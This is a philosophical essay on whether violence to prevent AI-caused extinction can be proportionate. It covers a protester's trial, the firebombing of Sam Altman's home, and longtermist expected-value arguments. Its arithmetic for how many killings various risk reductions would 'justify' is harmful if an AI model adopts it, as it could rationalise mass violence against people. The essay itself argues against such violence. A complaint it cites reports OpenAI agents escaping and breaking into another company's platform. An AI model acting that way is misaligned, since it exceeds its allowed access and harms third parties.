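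Kaufmyn could have met that condition easily. If blocking the door had lowered the risk of extinction by even one in a billion, it would have saved eight living people in expectation, while causing some trouble for OpenAI's staff. Showing that the blockade was necessary is much harder. She could have protested legally a few feet away, and it is doubtful that padlocking an office on a Saturday made extinction any less likely.

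The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that, according to her lawyer, the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off through community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

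The jurors probably considered the necessity defence, though the evidence is second-hand. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*, citing the Guardian, reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher who supported Kaufmyn, said the jury had rejected it. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), a report in Hebrew, likewise describes the jury as unpersuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. Neither report describes the judge's instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for the defence, so the jury heard from an expert who takes the danger seriously.

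Even if the judge allowed the defence, the verdict does not show which condition Kaufmyn failed to meet. The jurors may have thought that AI threatens everyone and still convicted her because she had legal ways to protest. A misdemeanour verdict also does not bind other courts. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, described the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters may endanger public safety as a means to an end, but the jurors could have convicted Kaufmyn because they thought the blockade was useless, without taking a view on that idea.

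Russell also appeared as a paid expert in the 2026 trial over Elon Musk's claim that Altman and OpenAI had betrayed the company's charitable mission. The judge kept the question of extinction out of the trial as far as she could. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers, according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

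### Whether developing AI is proportionate

Kaufmyn had to justify a small harm by the danger she hoped to avert, but one can also ask AI developers to justify creating that danger. In November 2026, lawyers for four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, prepared a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with past incidents, such as the July escape of hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, which broke into another company's online platform.

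*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* makes a broader argument from international law that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. It combines the human right to life with the precautionary principle, which it treats as a general principle of international law. Under that principle, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying preventive measures when an activity might do serious and irreversible harm.

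The article's claim that no aim could justify developing AI that killed everyone is hard to deny if extinction is the known result. But a developer risks extinction without knowing that it will happen, and whether she may do so depends on how large the risk is. The precautionary principle does not set a threshold for acceptable risk. It could also count against some ways of stopping AI, such as bombing a nuclear-armed state, which might also do serious and irreversible harm.

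The argument against developers can be very strong when it uses specific numbers. If building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of extinction, it causes 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. If proportionality requires saving 1,000 lives for each one lost, superintelligence would have to save 800 billion lives. Even if it were certain to save everyone on Earth whenever it did not kill them, the risk of extinction could be no more than about 0.1 percent to meet that requirement.

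A developer can reply that the ratio should not apply, because AI would endanger and benefit the same people. Everyone alive will die eventually, and advanced AI might cure the diseases that kill most of them. Suppose the average person has 40 years left and AI medicine would add another 40. A 10 percent risk of extinction shortens her expected life by four years, while a 90 percent chance of the extra years lengthens it by 36. She would be better off in expectation at any risk below 50 percent, and nobody would then have an ex ante claim against building the AI.

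This argument assumes that AI will certainly produce the medicine if it doesn't kill everyone. If the chance is 10 percent, the average person gains 3.6 years in expectation and loses four. An 85-year-old with five years left would still gain overall, because she risks only half a year. A child with 75 years left would risk seven and a half, so the child would have a claim against the gamble, and nobody has asked most people whether they accept it.

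Developers also say that someone else will build superintelligence if they don't. Scher and colleagues cite Musk as indicating that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If others would build it anyway, each company adds less to the risk than it seems to, and stopping one company would remove less of the risk. This weakens the case for attacking one company's data centres, but not the case for a treaty that binds all developers.

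Delaying superintelligence is an option between building it now and never building it. If waiting 20 years cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 2 percent, it would save 640 million living people in expectation. But about 60 million people die each year, or 1.2 billion over 20 years. If AI would have prevented more than about half of those deaths, the delay would lose more lives than it saved. If AI would have prevented a tenth of them, the delay would save about five times as many lives as it lost.

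If 100 trillion future people count, the same wait saves 8 trillion lives in expectation, and no plausible number of cures from AI medicine in the next 20 years could make up for that. A developer who defends speed by its benefits therefore has to give future people very little weight. But an opponent who gives them full weight also raises the number of people that proportionality would allow someone to kill to stop the developer. Suppose an attack must save 1,000 lives in expectation for each person it kills. An attack that lowered the risk by the same 8 percentage points would then be allowed to kill 640,000 people if only the living count, and everyone alive if 100 trillion future people count too.

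## The charge that the reasoning leads to fanaticism

Critics of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, say reasoning that could permit killing nearly everyone alive leads to fanaticism. They may mean either of two things.

Wilkinson defends fanaticism about small probabilities, which in his example affects only where a donor sends $2,000. This differs from political fanaticism, the willingness to commit grave wrongs for a cause. Political fanaticism does not depend on tiny probabilities, since revolutionaries who kill their opponents often think they have a good chance of winning.

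### From a small probability to a massacre

In his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016), the mathematician Olle Häggström shows how the first kind of fanaticism might lead to the second. He imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who he is or where in Germany he is. Häggström worries that a president who took Bostrom's arithmetic literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

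Germany has about 84 million people. The table is based on the assumption that the attack would remove the whole one-in-a-million risk and add no risk of its own.

| People at stake | Expected lives saved | Saved per death | More saved than killed? | Meets a required ratio of 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion living people | 8,000 | 0.0001 | no | no |
| 10¹⁴ future people | 100 million | 1.2 | yes | no |
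| 10¹⁶ future people | 10 billion | 120 | yes | no |
| 10¹⁸ future people | 1 trillion | 12,000 | yes | yes |

To order the attack, the president must believe that tiny probabilities count in full, that future people count in full, that large enough numbers can override the Germans' right not to be killed, and that his own estimates are good enough to act on. A donor could share Wilkinson's fanaticism about small probabilities and reject the other three beliefs.

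The president would also have to ignore the risk that the attack creates. A nuclear assault on Germany would almost certainly make extinction more likely by over one in a million, which would make the attack wrong on every row of the table. But the example could be changed to avoid this problem by imagining a weapon that kills everyone in Germany and endangers nobody else.

In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021), Haydn Belfield answers the worry about tiny probabilities by arguing that the real ones are larger. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thinks that good policies, such as arms control, could reduce the risk by 1 to 10 percent. Larger probabilities help with the first kind of fanaticism but make the second harder to avoid. Even 1 percent of Ord's estimate is about 0.17 percentage points.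 If all of that were a risk of extinction, then at a ratio of 1,000 it would be proportionate to kill about 13,000 people to remove it, or 167 million if 100 trillion future people count.

### When no price seems too high

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin described the political danger in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988). He argued that people who believe they can make humanity just, happy and harmonious for ever will think no sacrifice too great. He thought Lenin, Trotsky and Mao had believed something like this and were willing to sacrifice any number of people for an ideal society that never came about.

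Berlin's first objection was that the goal makes no sense, because real values such as liberty and equality conflict, and no society could have all of them in full. This has little force against preventing extinction, since someone can want humanity to survive without believing that it will ever be perfect. His second objection, that the deaths are certain and the ideal is not, does apply to the bombing of the secret laboratory, which would certainly kill people and would probably not affect whether humanity survives.

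Berlin's first objection becomes relevant again when the goal is more than survival. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Someone who killed people to bring about a technologically mature civilisation would be pursuing an ideal much like the ones Berlin feared. Belfield prefers Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's potential, because it leaves later generations free to decide what to do with that potential, even if they choose never to leave Earth.

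Peter Singer raised a similar worry about longtermism in *The Hinge of History* (2021). He wrote that Marx's vision of communism gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the promise of a thousand-year Reich did the same for the Nazis. Singer did not suggest that any longtermist would accept an atrocity, but he noted that Marx had not expected a regime to terrorise people in his name either. He thought that viewing everything in terms of existential risk can make other problems look tiny and seem to justify almost anything that helps humanity survive and spread beyond Earth. He recommended reducing the risk in ways that also help people now, such as education and poverty relief.

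Émile Torres, a former longtermist, thinks the danger is greater. In FARSIGHT's *Treacherous Utopia*, Torres argues that true believers could use longtermism to justify mass violence, and compares it with Nazism and with the Taiping rebellion, a utopian uprising in 19th-century China that killed over 30 million people. Torres's present-day example is Yudkowsky's essay in TIME. As Torres reconstructs the reasoning, a nuclear war might leave 3 billion survivors to rebuild civilisation, whereas superintelligent AI would leave nobody, so countries should risk the war.

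Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replies in the same article that he has never met a longtermist who condones violence. He adds that any ideology can be dangerous, and that although the search for justice led to the Gulag, that is no reason to give up on justice.

### Implication, misuse and neglect

Sandberg's reply is about how longtermists behave, so it does not answer the charge that their theory implies atrocities are sometimes right. That charge could be true even if nobody ever acted on the theory.

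Torres supports this charge with two cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people in 1,000 years. Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million happy people from being born in 1,000 years. A theory that only adds up welfare treats the losses as equal, so if we may torture Joey to stop him, we may torture Suzy too. Torres finds torturing Suzy clearly impermissible, whatever one thinks about torturing Joey. Longtermists can avoid this result by denying that creating future people can offset serious harm.

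Belfield calls the charge of justifying mass murder a classic objection to consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. He adds that longtermists do not have to be consequentialists, and that other moral theories may also permit terrible acts in extreme cases. But longtermism makes these extreme cases less rare. If 10¹⁶ future people count, an act that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 10 million lives in expectation. Rejecting consequentialism does not fully answer the charge, since threshold deontology, which allows moral rules to be broken when the stakes are high enough, can permit the same acts.

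A different charge is that believers will misuse the theory, whatever it implies. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argues that expecting an apocalypse can make people more willing to take extreme action. She points to the Islamic State and the Zizians, a group linked to six deaths whose leader came to embrace violence as a way to stop AI. But she cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. Hardly any of those more than 100 million people have attacked anyone, so the belief alone must be a very poor predictor of violence.

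Warnings about extinction can be true even if they inspire a few attacks, though such attacks would be a reason to state the warnings carefully. Abrams asks technology leaders to rely on facts rather than fear, but if the risk is high, an accurate account of the facts will frighten people.

Longtermists could also avoid violence entirely and still neglect lesser disasters. Torres objects to a passage in which Bostrom calls a catastrophe that humanity survives "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Avital Balwit, who then also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied that Bostrom suggests in the next sentence that we view both survivable and existential catastrophes as unimaginably bad. She argued that longtermists are deciding where a little extra money would help most, not how the world should spend all its money. When she wrote, longtermist causes received about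 $200 million a year, while philanthropists gave $5 billion to $9 billion to work on climate change.

This is a good defence of what longtermists were doing with a small budget, but it does not settle how much a government should spend on preventing extinction before it attends to famine. Proportionality does not settle that either, because it limits the harm people may do and does not cover failures to help.

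### Would the replies condemn an atrocity that worked?

Longtermists have several replies to the charge that they would have to endorse atrocities. To test these replies, suppose that killing a million innocent people would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. A reply limits what the theory can justify only if it still counts against the killing under that assumption; otherwise it is just a prediction that atrocities would not reduce the risk.

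MacAskill gives both kinds of reply in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He predicts that naive calculations in favour of harmful acts will almost never be correct in practice. He also limits the theory by saying that violating someone's rights would be wrong even on the rare occasions when it had better long-term consequences. This constraint gives less protection if it is only nearly absolute, because extinction is the harm most likely to override it.

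Balwit thinks moral uncertainty also makes longtermists less extreme, and cites a book on the subject by MacAskill, Ord and Krister Bykvist. They treat uncertainty about morality much like uncertainty about facts, at least when moral theories can be compared on one scale. They multiply an option's value under each theory by the probability that the theory is true.

But this method may justify the killing. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that only living people count and that killing one person is as bad as 1,000 deaths. On that theory, killing a million people saves 80 million lives but does harm equal to a billion deaths, for a net value of −920 million lives. She gives the remaining 1 percent to a theory that treats killing the same way but also counts 100 trillion future people, which makes the net value about +1 trillion. The weighted total is about +9 billion lives, so under this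 method she should approve of the killing because of a theory she thinks is almost certainly false.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss this problem, which they also call fanaticism. One way to avoid it is a moral parliament, which Bostrom and Ord developed. Each theory gets seats in proportion to its probability, and imaginary delegates bargain over what to do. Delegates with 1 percent of the seats cannot decide the outcome just by claiming that the stakes are enormous. This limits what someone may do only if she is not already confident in the theory that favours killing.

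Another reply appeals to cooperation. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord warns against taking irreversible action alone, and says that one person acting without integrity could stain the whole cause. If the objection is only that violence damages trust, it fails when nobody will find out who was responsible. Another version of the objection applies even then. Many groups believe that millions of lives depend on their cause, and they disagree with each other. If each may kill based on its own estimates, nobody is safe. A longtermist who rejects that arrangement as unfair has a reason not to kill the million people, even if she would succeed in secret.

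The historical record of violence supports only a prediction about whether violence would work. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, found that 53 percent of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. These campaigns mostly aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation, which is very different from stopping a technology. And a 26 percent chance of success would be more than enough to justify the killing if the risk of failure were the only objection to it.

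### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who the authorities say went on to threaten OpenAI's headquarters.

Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* cites an FBI complaint that says the suspect in the attack at Altman's home was carrying a document about the danger of AI, in which he wrote about killing Altman and listed other executives and investors. The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* adds that, according to the authorities, he wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example.

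California prosecutors charged him with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, attempted arson, and attempted criminal threats. He pleaded not guilty in May, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). The state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors have also charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives.

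Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, says that he had advocated peaceful measures against AI and did not want to hurt anyone. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July the judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack and was now receiving treatment. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for mental health diversion, but the defence was not pursuing it at that point.

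Months before the attack, he had discussed violence against technology executives with the producers of a podcast. Newsmax's *Altman Suspect Urged 'Luigi-ing' Tech CEOs* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he rejected it in a recorded interview as "not practical". If he is guilty, he did not hold to that objection for long. But if Ward is right about the psychosis, the case is weak evidence of how well arguments restrain people who can weigh them.

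Moreno-Gama had posted on an open chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he was not a formal member. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told CNN that the group exists to give people a peaceful and democratic way to act. Stop AI, the group behind the blockade of OpenAI's offices, said Moreno-Gama had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. According to Duffy, Stop AI also said it had removed its co-founders after they made provocative statements about violence in 2025.

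### Does the argument have a ceiling?

Some critics blamed the extinction argument itself. *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, an article in the partisan newsletter Dossier, says people who warn of extinction have created an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". It treats a shooting two days after the firebombing as a second attack on Altman, although OpenAI said the shooting had no connection with him. It accepts that the groups' condemnations seem sincere, but asks what they would do if petitions and democracy failed. It argues that if they are consistent utilitarians, they should support more extreme measures as the threatened harm grows.

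This is the argument that proportionality forbids nothing, but it leaves out whether the act would make extinction less likely. Dossier goes straight from how terrible extinction would be to what someone may do about it.

Yudkowsky addressed that step in an essay after the attack. He argued that no single executive, researcher or company is essential to building superintelligence, and that if one company collapsed, others would buy its chips and hire its staff. He said that stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compared private violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not work however desperate the parent is. In his view, only a worldwide ban could prevent extinction, and violence makes people less willing to support one. He ended by saying he wanted to save everyone, including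 Altman.

Yudkowsky needs to claim that private violence does not lower the risk of extinction at all, or raises it. Claiming that violence would achieve almost nothing is not enough, because if 100 trillion future people count, lowering the risk by one in a billion saves 100,000 lives in expectation. The likely backlash against violence supports him, but the evidence is mixed. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told CNN that radical outbursts can sometimes make a movement's moderates more credible.

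We can answer the moral question before sociologists settle that disagreement. Nobody can tell whether an effect as small as one in a billion is positive or negative, so such an effect cannot overcome the presumption against harming people. On McMahan's account of liability, the practical objection is also a moral one, because useless violence wrongs its victim even if the victim is responsible for a threat.

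In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects political violence more directly, saying that it is ineffective and would be immoral even if it worked. He explains that people who worry about AI usually stress that violence would not work because they already agree that it is immoral, so only its ineffectiveness needs arguing. He thinks it absurd to treat their silence about morality as evidence that they would kill if they expected to succeed.

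This rejection sets a limit that does not depend on predictions, but it may not persuade anyone who is seriously considering violence. The forum post *taking political violence seriously*, about a friend who feels drawn to it, argues that flat condemnations like this one do not answer such people. Yudkowsky's argument at least starts from their goal of preventing extinction. But if it were the only objection they accepted, they might decide in favor of violence as soon as they thought they had found an attack that would work.

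### Private violence and state enforcement

Mowshowitz rejects violence except where the state needs it to enforce the law, and Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce a treaty against superintelligence, by airstrike if necessary. Critics find it suspicious that people who condemn a firebombing by one man would support government airstrikes.

After the attack, the podcaster Liron Shapira and the AI engineer John Alioto debated this in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Shapira argues that proposing a treaty is not a call for violence, even if governments might eventually have to use force against violators, as with every law. Alioto objects that Yudkowsky's proposal in TIME made no exception for allies or for countries that had never signed the treaty. He says it would apply even to a data centre under the Kremlin, and that people work in data centres.

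A person can consistently support the use of force by states and reject its use by individuals. Most people think that courts may imprison kidnappers but neighbours may not. Yudkowsky argues that force in a well-run state is predictable and avoidable because people can learn the rules and obey them, whereas nobody can plan around every stranger who might decide that they deserve to die. nablatheta, in *Terrorism is bad actually*, adds that when only the state may use force, a weak person can take a powerful company to court and win because she is right. A treaty could also stop every AI project at once, which a lone attacker could not do.

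These reasons support force that works like law, which state force doesn't always do. Parliament fought Charles I partly because it thought the king was breaking the rules he was supposed to uphold. A government that kills people without warning or trial is no more predictable than a vigilante, and probably much more dangerous.

Alioto's example is also harder to justify than ordinary law enforcement, because a country that has not signed the treaty has not agreed to the rule, even if it was warned. A night guard at its data centre may never have heard of the treaty and cannot avoid the missile by obeying it. Mowshowitz's exception for enforcing the law may not cover such a strike, since the treaty does not legally bind that country.

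The strike would also have to be proportionate. A government with official authority to strike would avoid the objection that one person has no right to decide for everyone else, but the guard has the same right not to be killed whether the attacker is a government or a private citizen.

### Distrusting the conclusion

Some people would reject an argument for atrocity before finding the mistake in it. In a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argued that human brains evolved to seek power and to come up with good excuses for taking it, and that people who say they are seizing power for the good of the tribe usually believe it. He concluded that humans should follow rules against such acts even when breaking them seems to be for the best. A reply to the forum post *why is violence against ai labs a taboo* defends the taboo on similar grounds and expresses doubt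 about people who think their own case is an exception.

Even a careful person should be suspicious of her own conclusion that an atrocity is required to save humanity, if such cases are rare. Suppose people consider committing an atrocity for this reason in a million different situations, and it would work in only 100 of them. Someone who recognises 90 percent of the real cases and is mistaken about only 1 percent of the others will approve 90 justified atrocities and 9,999 unjustified ones. She is therefore right less than 1 percent of the time when she concludes that an atrocity is required.

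Distrusting her own judgment restrains her only if she refuses to act on the conclusion at all. Treating that distrust as one more discount for uncertainty is not enough. Suppose she thinks that an atrocity would certainly prevent otherwise certain extinction, and she multiplies the 100 trillion future lives at stake by her success rate of 0.9 percent. That still leaves about 900 billion expected lives. If proportionality requires saving 1,000 expected lives for each person killed, she could kill almost 900 million people.

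Whether that refusal does more good than harm again depends on whether future people count. She is right about once in 112 times. If only the living count, the break-even point for a massacre of 100 million people is about one in 80, so her record is just bad enough to support a ban. If 100 trillion future people also count, the break-even point is below one in a million, and her record is far better than that. A longtermist who wants to keep the ban therefore needs a reason other than the number of lives it saves, such as a constraint against killing or the unfairness of letting each group act on its own estimates.

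It can also be reasonable to distrust the argument because of its conclusion. Someone who is surer that massacring a city is wrong than they are of the premises that seem to justify it should conclude that at least one premise is false. But they cannot learn from this which premise is false, so it does not help them decide what lesser harms the remaining premises would justify.

Confidence in a moral conviction can also be misplaced, as it was when most people saw nothing wrong with slavery. Those who hid escaped slaves were right to trust an unpopular conclusion. An argument for doing terrible things to other people should arouse suspicion, but unpopularity alone should not.

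A government should apply the same suspicion to itself before it bombs a foreign data centre, since officials can talk themselves into a massacre as easily as anyone else. It can at least ask outsiders, including some who doubt the danger, to look for mistakes in its estimates. Developers have reason to suspect themselves too. A developer who thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, but concludes that he must build it because he is more responsible than his rivals, has also reached a conclusion that gives him great power and endangers everyone else.
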